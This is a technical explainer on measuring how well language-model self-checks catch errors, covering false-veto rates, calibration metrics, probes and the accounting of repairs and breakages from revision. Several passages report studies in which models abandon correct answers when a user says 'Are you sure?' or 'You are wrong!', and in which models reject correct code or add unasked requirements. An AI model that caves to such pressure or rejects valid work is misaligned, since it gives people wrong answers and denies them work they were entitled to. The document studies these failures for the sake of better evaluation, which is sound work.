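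*d′* = *z*(error recall) − *z*(false-veto rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(error recall) + *z*(false-veto rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, because half the area under the curve lies to the left of its centre. In the running example, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(5%) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 1.90 and *c* is about 0.70.

This means the average wrong output gives 1.90 standard deviations more evidence of error than the average correct one. A neutral threshold would lie halfway between the two averages. The system's threshold is 0.70 standard deviations above that midpoint, so it is biased against vetoing. A negative *c* would mean a bias toward vetoing.

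The table shows what happens if only the threshold moves. The precision figures assume the original 80% baseline accuracy.

| *d′* | *c* | Error recall | False-veto rate | Veto precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 1.20 | 40% | 1.6% | 86% |
| 1.90 | 0.70 | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 1.90 | 0 | 83% | 17% | 55% |
| 1.90 | −0.50 | 93% | 33% | 41% |

The check was equally able to tell wrong answers from correct ones at 60% recall and at 83%, so the increase doesn't mean that it improved. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed errors and rejected correct answers each cause.

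Some researchers use a simpler measure, the Youden index, which is error recall minus the false-veto rate. *VerifierBench* calls it "normalized balanced accuracy". A check that passes every answer or vetoes every answer scores zero, and baseline accuracy does not affect the index. But the index changes with the threshold. It is 55 points in the running example and would be 66 points at a neutral threshold with the same *d′*, so a difference in the index does not prove a difference in sensitivity.

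If the check vetoes every wrong output or no correct ones, *d′* has no finite value, because *z* is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of vetoes and 1 to the number of outputs in each group before calculating the rates. The result then depends partly on the sample size, so an evaluator should not read much into small differences in *d′* between checks with almost perfect recall.

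The assumption of equal spread can also fail. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small open models on factual questions. The evidence was the average log-probability that a model gave the words of its answer. In all 42 conditions, this score varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. If the same is true of the evidence behind a veto, *d′* will change when only the threshold moves. Suppose the spread of that evidence among wrong outputs is 0.6 times its spread among correct ones. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the false-veto rate from 5% to 11.5% would then raise recall from 60% to 84%, and *d′* from the standard formula would rise from 1.90 to about 2.2. To detect this, an evaluator needs pairs of rates from several thresholds, which confidence scores can supply.

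Cacioli also tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the criterion, and found that raising it changed the answers too. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. To measure the effect of changing the self-check, an evaluator therefore has to run both versions of the self-check on the same saved outputs.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

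The GPT-4o figures at the start of this section come from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which tested models on the same programs with different prompts. Jin and Chen collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

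The table compares the shortest prompt with the longest on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The values of *d′* and *c* were calculated from the rates that Jin and Chen report, using the correction for extreme rates.

| Model | Faulty code rejected | Correct code rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% → 100% | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.6 → 2.1 | −0.6 → −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% → 99.4% | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.6 → 2.7 | −0.6 → −1.0 |
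| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.4 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% → 95.1% | 35.9% → 48.8% | 1.8 → 1.7 | −0.6 → −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% → 93.9% | 57.3% → 84.1% | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.6 → −1.3 |

All five models became more likely to reject code, and none became clearly better at telling faulty code from correct code. Claude's small improvement depends on three faulty programs, and GPT-4o's decline is uncertain because its recall reached 100%. The longer prompt led GPT-4o to catch four more faulty programs and reject 77 more correct ones.

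The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the extra rejections probably came from the request itself and not from anything the model discovered while explaining. If the deployed prompt also asks for a fix, an evaluator who tests the self-check with only a yes-or-no question may therefore get the wrong false-veto rate, even if the system records its verdict before revising.

Asking for an explanation does not always make a model stricter. On HumanEval, the middle prompt made Mistral accept more faulty programs (14.6%, up from 6.7%) and reject fewer correct ones (31.1%, down from 35.9%). Developers would have to test a new wording on their own model to know whether it makes the model stricter or more lenient.

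Jin and Chen also classified the reasons that models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without an example that would demonstrate it. In another 14.1%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A developer might reduce wrong rejections by requiring the model to give a specific input on which it claims the program fails, then running the program on that input.

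These rates probably overstate how often models reject their own correct code, because the programs were benchmark solutions and models tend to be more lenient towards their own work. The change in rates between prompts is better evidence than the rates, because each model was tested on the same programs with every prompt.

### False vetoes that cluster

A self-check with a 5% false-veto rate might reject 5% of correct answers regardless of how hard the question is. It might instead reject 7 of 700 correct answers to easy questions and 33 of 100 correct answers to hard ones, which is also 40 of 800, or 5%. The second self-check would mostly reject answers to hard questions, where a correct answer is hardest to replace.

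Mathematics checkers can also reject too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that judged solutions without a reference answer and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct responses overall while accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones. But a language model checking answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was more lenient, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of correct ones. Almost all the rates in the survey come from fixed sets of outputs, and the wrong responses in the AceMath test were synthetic, so these figures may not carry over to a model checking its own work.

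*VerifierBench*, published in October 2026, has the clearest evidence of clustering. For each of 222 tasks, an agent wrote a program to check solutions. The benchmark then ran that program on hidden correct and incorrect solutions. The correct ones included valid alternatives to the reference solution, such as a different fix for the same bug. All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting wrong solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting correct ones (21.1% to 70.2%). GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score, but its checkers failed to accept about a third of the correct solutions.

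Part of that shortfall came from crashes and missing verdicts. But in the detailed records for nine of the models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In the earlier batch of 222 checkers written by Astra, two-thirds did not reject everything, and these rejected only about 3% of correct solutions, with each task weighted equally.

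A checker that rejects everything catches every error, so it raises average error recall but is useless. An evaluator can find these cases by counting the tasks on which the checker never accepts a correct solution. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) similarly recommends checking models' self-reports for blanket response patterns before interpreting the answers.

*VerifierBench* traced the false rejections by 16 Astra checkers to conditions that the tasks did not impose. In a task about office products, one checker searched for relevant items using a keyword list that left out headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions. In a banking task, another checker's list of permitted tools left out one that the agent was allowed to use, and it also rejected all nine correct solutions.

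The agents had tested these checkers without discovering the problem. Eight of the 16 had accepted at least one solution that the agent believed to be correct, but every such solution happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. The other eight had never accepted a correct solution in testing, and the agents submitted them anyway. Requiring a checker to accept one known correct solution would expose those eight. Exposing the first eight would take a second correct solution that differs from the first in some way the task allows.

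These 16 cases were chosen to explain known failures, so they do not show how common each cause is. The benchmark's acceptance rates also include solutions by authors other than the checker's. A checker may reject its own author's solution less often because the checker and the solution are likely to share assumptions.

### "Are you sure?"

Developers sometimes prompt a self-check by expressing doubt about the answer, but experiments in 2023 showed that this could make answers worse. *Are You Sure?* (2023) challenged models' answers with that question and with stronger versions, including one from a user who claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics, and accuracy fell. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tried more neutral instructions, such as telling the model that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". The models still changed more correct answers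 to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

The problem persists in some newer models. In *Certainty robustness*, a preprint from the company TELUS Digital, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After each first answer, they tried "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" in separate conversations. The people who graded the results did not know which model had answered.

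| Model | Correct answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Correct answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
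| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

GPT-5.2 gave up more correct answers when asked a question than when told it was wrong, while Claude gave up far more when told it was wrong. Each model's false-veto rate therefore depends on how it is challenged. The percentages also include only the cases where the model ended up with a wrong answer, so the true false-veto rate could be higher if a model sometimes doubts a correct answer, works through the problem again and returns to it.

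Saadat and Nemzer combine the results into a "robustness" score, which equals the average of accuracy before and after the challenge. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 33.5% after "Are you sure?", giving it a score of 50. A model that was right half the time and never changed an answer would also score 50, so the score alone does not show how stable a model's answers are.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, shows the effect of wording more precisely by using the same first answers each time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. When the next message was "I think that's wrong", it lost 71 of the correct answers and fixed 12 of the 81 wrong ones. When the model was instead told not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, it lost five correct answers and fixed none. The cautious instruction prevented most of the false vetoes but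 also removed the benefit of checking, as one would expect if it had mainly shifted the model's criterion for rejecting an answer.

Tran also tried a plain request to answer again, which made 12 correct answers wrong and fixed four wrong ones. This suggests that a few of the 71 losses would have happened without any expression of doubt.

No form of challenge is reliably the most harmful. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged the answers of two small models, Qwen and Llama, in several ways. Qwen abandoned correct answers more often after a simple "Are you sure?" than after an emotional appeal, and Llama did the opposite. Across all challenges, the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the correct one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

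A critique that argues against a correct answer can make a model drop it, even without expressing doubt. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed models to write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. They then showed each argument to the same model in a new conversation, after the model had answered the question correctly. The seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. When the researchers also told each model that it had written the argument itself, the rate rose for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

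This matters for self-checks that ask for a critique, because the revision step usually presents the critique as the model's own. But Nikeghbal and colleagues started only from correct answers. A model that switched often may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, or it may have accepted any argument it read. Giving the model arguments for the right option after it answered wrongly would help distinguish these two explanations.

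## Testing whether confidence matches correctness

If a self-check gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the developer has to accept whatever balance of missed errors and false vetoes the prompt produces. If it gives a number instead, such as an 80% chance that the output is correct, the developer can choose the cut-off below which the system vetoes. The numbers may be poorly calibrated, but a developer with enough labelled outputs can correct for that. For example, if outputs given 80% are right 60% of the time, the developer can read every "80%" as 60%. The numbers may also discriminate poorly, which is harder to fix, because no such adjustment can separate correct outputs from wrong ones that get the same numbers.

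### Where the number comes from

The confidence score that takes the least compute uses the probability the model gave each word of its answer as it wrote. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This penalises long answers, so researchers often average the logarithms instead. Both versions measure how likely the wording was. A correct answer that can be phrased in many ways may score low because its probability is split among the phrasings.

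Another method, known as P(True), is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True" as the next word without letting the model write anything. Kadavath and colleagues described it in 2022. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ask for "Yes" or "No" and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which excludes any probability on other words.

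A model can also state its confidence as part of its reply, which works even with commercial systems that return only text. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence by choosing from ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

Measuring agreement among samples also requires only the model's text output, but it takes more compute because the evaluator asks the same question many times. The evaluator then groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. If 14 of 15 answers agree, the confidence score is high.

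The last source is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the answer). The evaluator needs access to the model's internals and labelled outputs to train the probe on. A probe can pick up patterns that hold only for the questions it was trained on, so the evaluator should test it on a different set of questions.

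### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose the system in the running example gives each of its 1,000 outputs one of four confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 470 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each group. For a perfectly calibrated system, every point lies on the diagonal. All four points here fall below it, so the system is overconfident at every level, especially when its confidence is low.

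Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

ECE = Σ (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident system can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

When confidence can take any value, the evaluator has to sort the outputs into bins first. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9. With equal-width bins, most outputs of a confident model fall into the top one or two, and the other bins may hold too few for a reliable estimate. Bins with equal numbers of outputs avoid this, but one bin may cover a wide range of confidence.

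Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose one bin holds 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.81, 91 of them correct, and 100 with a confidence of 0.89, 79 of them correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every confidence in it is off by 0.10.

Narrow bins can overstate calibration error, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error. With ten equal bins and an accuracy of about 80% in each, a perfectly calibrated system would have a measured ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 outputs and about 0.10 on 100. Evaluators comparing two systems should therefore use the same number of outputs and the same bins for both.

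The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An output given a confidence of 0.95 has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is correct and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The system in the table scores about 0.13. Giving every output a confidence of 0.8, the baseline accuracy, would score 0.16, so the system's confidence levels add some information. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score does not show which of them is weak.

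AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means wrong outputs tend to get higher confidence than correct ones. The system in the table has an AUROC of 0.78.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots error recall against the false-veto rate at every possible cut-off. In the example, vetoing outputs that score below 0.6 gives a recall of 30% and a false-veto rate of 5%. Vetoing those below 0.8 raises these to 60% and 16%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any recalibration that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

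### Perfect calibration with different false-veto rates

Suppose three scores rate the same 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct. Score A gives 0.4 to 200 outputs, of which 80 are correct, and 0.9 to the other 800, of which 720 are correct. Score B gives 0.8 to every output. Score C gives 0.7 to the outputs that A scored 0.4 and 1.0 to those that A scored 0.9. The system vetoes any output with a score below 0.5.

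| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.146 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Error recall | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| False-veto rate | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A vetoes 120 of the 200 wrong outputs and 80 of the 800 correct ones, while B vetoes nothing. B's false-veto rate of zero does not reflect skill, because B cannot tell outputs apart.

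C is the worst calibrated of the three but is still more useful than B. If the developer moves the cut-off to 0.8, C vetoes exactly the same outputs as A. Poor calibration made 0.5 the wrong cut-off for C, but the scores still help distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Calibration does make the false-veto rate predictable. If *v* is the share of outputs vetoed, *s* their average confidence and *a* the baseline accuracy, then for a perfectly calibrated score

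false-veto rate = *v* × *s* ÷ *a*

error recall = *v* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

For A, the false-veto rate is 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 10% and the recall is 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 60%. The average confidence over all outputs equals *a*, so a developer could estimate both rates on new outputs without labelling them, as long as the calibration held. To lower the false-veto rate without losing recall, the developer needs a score that discriminates better between correct and incorrect outputs. The self-check in the running example has the same 60% recall as A but half as many false vetoes.

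### Real models

Two models' confidence scores can separate correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well and still differ greatly in calibration. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven question sets. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GLM-4 9B had an AUROC of 0.833 and Gemma 3 12B had 0.820. Their accuracies were also close, at 82% and 79%. But Gemma's ECE was 0.200, eight times GLM's 0.025.

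A low ECE means little when nearly every answer is right. Qwen3 30B solved 96.4% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and had an ECE of 0.026. If it had claimed complete certainty about every answer, its ECE would have been only 0.036.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared P(True) with two scores that don't require asking the model a second question. Both use the log-probabilities of the words in each multiple-choice option. One averages them, and the other adds them up. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on TruthfulQA.

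| Score | ARC: AUROC | ARC: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0.555 | 0.166 | 0.593 | 0.123 |
| Summed | 0.753 | 0.155 | 0.742 | 0.252 |
| P(True) | 0.886 | 0.239 | 0.667 | 0.351 |

On ARC, P(True) ranked the answers far better than the averaged score but was less well calibrated. A developer could use P(True) to decide which answers to veto but should not show it to users as a probability. On TruthfulQA, the summed score ranked answers better than P(True) and didn't require asking the model another question. The comparison with the summed score is inexact because that score sometimes selects a different option as the model's answer.

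TinyLlama, the smallest of the five models in the study, came close to score B. On TruthfulQA, its averaged score had an ECE of 0.040 and an AUROC of 0.562, so it roughly matched accuracy overall but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363, so it was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. All five models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the study used only multiple-choice questions.

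AUROC summarises every cut-off, including ones nobody would use. On ARC, P(True) had a higher AUROC than the summed score for Phi-2 (0.759 against 0.693). But if the system released only the highest-scoring half of its answers, 26.8% of the released answers would be wrong with P(True) and 25.3% with the summed score. Part of the reason may again be that the two scores cover different answers. Evaluators should still compare error recall and false-veto rates at the cut-off they intend to use.

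In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on PopQA, a set of factual questions that covers many obscure subjects. The model could answer or say that it didn't know. When it declined, they made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

They compared two ways of withholding 43.6% of the answers. In the first, they withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence. In the second, the model chose when to decline. Its prompt set a reward for a right answer, a smaller reward for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and gave general principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The following rates count a withheld answer as a veto.

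| | Cut-off on stated confidence | Announced payoffs and principles |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all answers | 0.172 | 0.104 |
| Brier score, all answers | 0.218 | 0.186 |
| Error recall | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| False-veto rate | 17.8% | 19.2% |

The second method reduced the calibration error by 40%, but it caught slightly fewer errors and withheld slightly more correct answers. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, the same method improved both calibration and the choice of answers to withhold.

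ECE also depends on which answers are included. Under the first method, it was 0.202 for only the answers that GPT-5 mini released, compared with 0.172 for all its answers. The other rates imply that the model was right about 46% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 46% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.25. The model's stated confidence under the first method scored only a little better. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and these results may not hold for the largest current ones.

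### How training changes confidence

Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, makes the model overconfident. A response with even a slight advantage becomes more probable with each round of training, until its probability is close to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce example answers, so its probabilities should more closely match how often each answer occurs in the examples.

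In one experiment, Qwen3 4B received three kinds of further training on the same data. Fine-tuning reduced the model's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data covered all seven test tasks and included the self-check question, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

The results for the other two kinds of training are less clear than the abstract suggests. ECE fell to 0.135 with reinforcement learning and 0.117 with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, although Xie and colleagues claim in the abstract that both made confidence less reliable. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays just as confident. AUROC was almost unchanged with reinforcement learning (0.809) and fell with DPO (0.785). The original model had already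 been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not test its effect on a model without that training.

In one test, the system looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a cut-off. Before fine-tuning, most of the model's confidence scores were close to 0 or 1, so raising the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 21.5% to 30.6%. After fine-tuning, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

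### Errors that repeat in every sample

Agreement among samples is a useful sign of correctness only if a model's wrong answers vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked whether they did by comparing the model's most likely answer to each question with 15 randomly sampled ones. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

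They then tested several confidence scores on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. For each kind of error, they measured how well each score separated those errors from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Source of the score | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
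| Answer-token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the scores that need no training, agreement was the best at detecting errors when the wrong answers varied across samples, and the worst when the model repeated the same wrong answer. Such a self-consistent error has complete agreement by definition, while some correct answers have less, so the error often gets the higher score. The other scores also did worse on self-consistent errors, but most still had some ability to detect them.

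An evaluator who reports one AUROC for all errors will miss this difference. Suppose 80 of the 200 errors in the running example are self-consistent. A self-check that vetoes an output only when the samples disagree can catch at most the other 120, so its error recall cannot exceed 60%. More samples would help only if one of them gave a different answer.

The limit may matter more for larger models. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. The largest models tested had about 70 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the trend may not continue in current systems.

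Different models seldom shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on another model's activations as it read the answer, and combined it with the first. This raised AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 on the same question set. Because this check depends on a second model, the result does not measure how well a system can check itself.

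### What Gemma's confidence predicts

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer predicts its later verdict on that answer and the success of a revision. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning and chose one of the ten confidence phrases each time. It then judged each answer in a new prompt and, after seeing its verdict, answered again. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random sampling could not have changed an answer.

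For the first answers, stated confidence was better calibrated than answer-token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.20. With this many questions, chance would account for an ECE of only about 0.01 if the evaluator used ten bins. The two measures separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token probabilities.

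Gemma accepted nearly all its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It accepted 11% of answers that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of answers from an unrelated topic. The prompt also attributed the answers that weren't Gemma's to a "candidate", which may explain part of the difference.

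Stated confidence predicted Gemma's verdicts better than token probabilities did. Among wrong answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.737 for predicting which ones Gemma would reject, while token probabilities had 0.481, no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates an answer after writing it, using information that the token probabilities do not contain.

To look for this evaluation, they trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the request for a verdict. The probe predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the combination.

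These high figures measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is correct. Gemma accepts 68% of its errors, so a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would miss those errors too.

The activations at the line break seem to help produce the verdict. When the researchers replaced the input for the answer's words with averages from other questions, *d′* fell from 1.17 to 0.09 across 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activations at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of the loss. But disrupting only the line break in an otherwise normal run had almost no effect. The last word of the answer seems to carry much of the same information.

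The probe was much weaker at predicting which errors Gemma could fix. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Stated confidence did not predict which revisions succeeded (AUROC 0.524), and neither did the strength of the verdict (0.531). The probe reached 0.614, so it would score a successful revision above a failed one about 61% of the time. This is better than chance but too weak to support the abstract's claim that the signal encodes whether the model "has the knowledge to fix it." A developer who used the probe to decide which answers to revise would still make many mistakes.

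Other tests gave higher figures, though some were easier. The AUROC was 0.679 for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions. It was 0.862 when Gemma classified the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, but a model that rejects one of three labels has only two left to choose from. It was between 0.81 and 0.86 when Gemma corrected GPT-4o's wrong answers. Gemma had previously answered most of those questions correctly, so the probe may mainly have detected whether Gemma already knew the answer.

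### Confidence after repeated revision

A model's confidence may be less reliable for revised answers than for first answers. Huang and colleagues had two models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, then comment on their answers and revise them over several rounds. They measured confidence using the models' token probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with more rounds, and by the fifth round, high-confidence answers were correct less often than at the start.

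A model's ECE can rise without the model becoming more confident. One of the models, Llama 2 7B, became less accurate with each round when asked to revise without step-by-step reasoning, so its ECE would have risen even if its confidence had stayed the same. The other, a version of Llama 8B trained on R1's reasoning, eventually became more accurate, but its high-confidence answers became less reliable. The second result is better evidence that repeated revision can make confidence misleading, although both models are small and old.

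Evaluators can separate the two causes by recording average confidence and accuracy after each round. In the running example, revision raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. If average confidence was also 80% before revision, it can rise to 84% without making the system overconfident on average. If it rises to 95%, the system has become overconfident by 11 points, even though its answers have improved.

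Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the confidence scores with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number before converting them into probabilities. A larger number makes the model less confident. They tried applying it before the first round, after every round, or only after the last.

In their abstract, they call correcting confidence after every round the most effective method, but in the results they describe, a single correction after the last round gave a much lower ECE than the other two methods. Correcting Llama 2 only before the first round left it with a higher ECE than no correction at all. They suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence again and so undoes the earlier correction. A developer should therefore fit the correction to final outputs, then measure ECE on labelled outputs that were not used for fitting.

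## Counting what revision repairs and what it breaks

Revision raises accuracy only if it repairs more outputs than it breaks. In the running example, it raises accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the same correction and corruption rates would lower the accuracy of a system that started at 95%.

### The accuracy identity

Let *a* be baseline accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *γ* (gamma) the corruption rate. Wrong outputs make up 1 − *a* of the total, and revision repairs a share *c* of them. Correct outputs make up *a* of the total, and revision breaks a share *γ* of them. So

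change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *γ*

In the example, this is 0.2 × 30% − 0.8 × 2.5% = 4 points. The equation is exact for any set of outputs on which the evaluator has measured both rates, because it is only a count of what happened. Reitich separates this accounting from prediction, which applies the rates to outputs that nobody has scored.

If both rates stay the same while baseline accuracy changes, the equation gives these results:

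| Baseline accuracy | Repaired per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 12.5 | +13.8 points |
| 80% | 60 | 20 | +4.0 points |
| 92.3% | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 95% | 15 | 23.8 | −0.9 points |
| 99% | 3 | 24.8 | −2.2 points |

Accuracy rises only if

*c* > *γ* × *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

For revision to raise accuracy from a baseline of 80%, the correction rate (*c*) must be more than 4 times the corruption rate (*γ*). At a baseline of 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high, so a corruption rate of 2.5% requires a correction rate above 47.5%. If the corruption rate at that baseline exceeds 5.3%, revision lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. In general, revision raises accuracy only if the baseline is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *γ*), which is 92.3% in the example.

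When the system revises only the outputs it vetoes, the break-even condition becomes a minimum for veto precision:

veto precision > damage rate ÷ (repair rate + damage rate)

In the example, the repair and damage rates are both 50%, so more than half of the vetoes must be right for revision to raise accuracy. If the developer cut the damage rate to 10%, revision would break even with one right veto in six. The same self-check would then raise accuracy by about 1 point from a baseline of 95%, even though most of its vetoes would still fall on correct outputs. A developer can therefore make revision worthwhile by improving how the system handles false vetoes, without reducing their number.

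### Testing the change on paired outputs

The evaluator scores the same 1,000 tasks before and after revision, so the two accuracy figures are not independent samples. McNemar's test accounts for this by comparing only the outputs that changed from wrong to correct or from correct to wrong. If revision had no net effect, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. The example has 60 repairs and 20 breakages, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times.

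Pairing also narrows the confidence interval. The 95% interval around the 4-point gain runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points, but it would run from 0.6 to 7.4 if the evaluator treated the two scores as separate samples.

Detecting harm in an accurate system takes many more tasks. At a baseline accuracy of 95%, the example's rates would give about 15 repairs and 24 breakages in 1,000 tasks, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. The evaluator would need about 4,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

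### What totals leave unknown

An evaluator who has only the total scores cannot run a paired test. In the GPT-4 experiment by Huang and colleagues, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich's bounds of 8 to 17 broken answers imply a corruption rate between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

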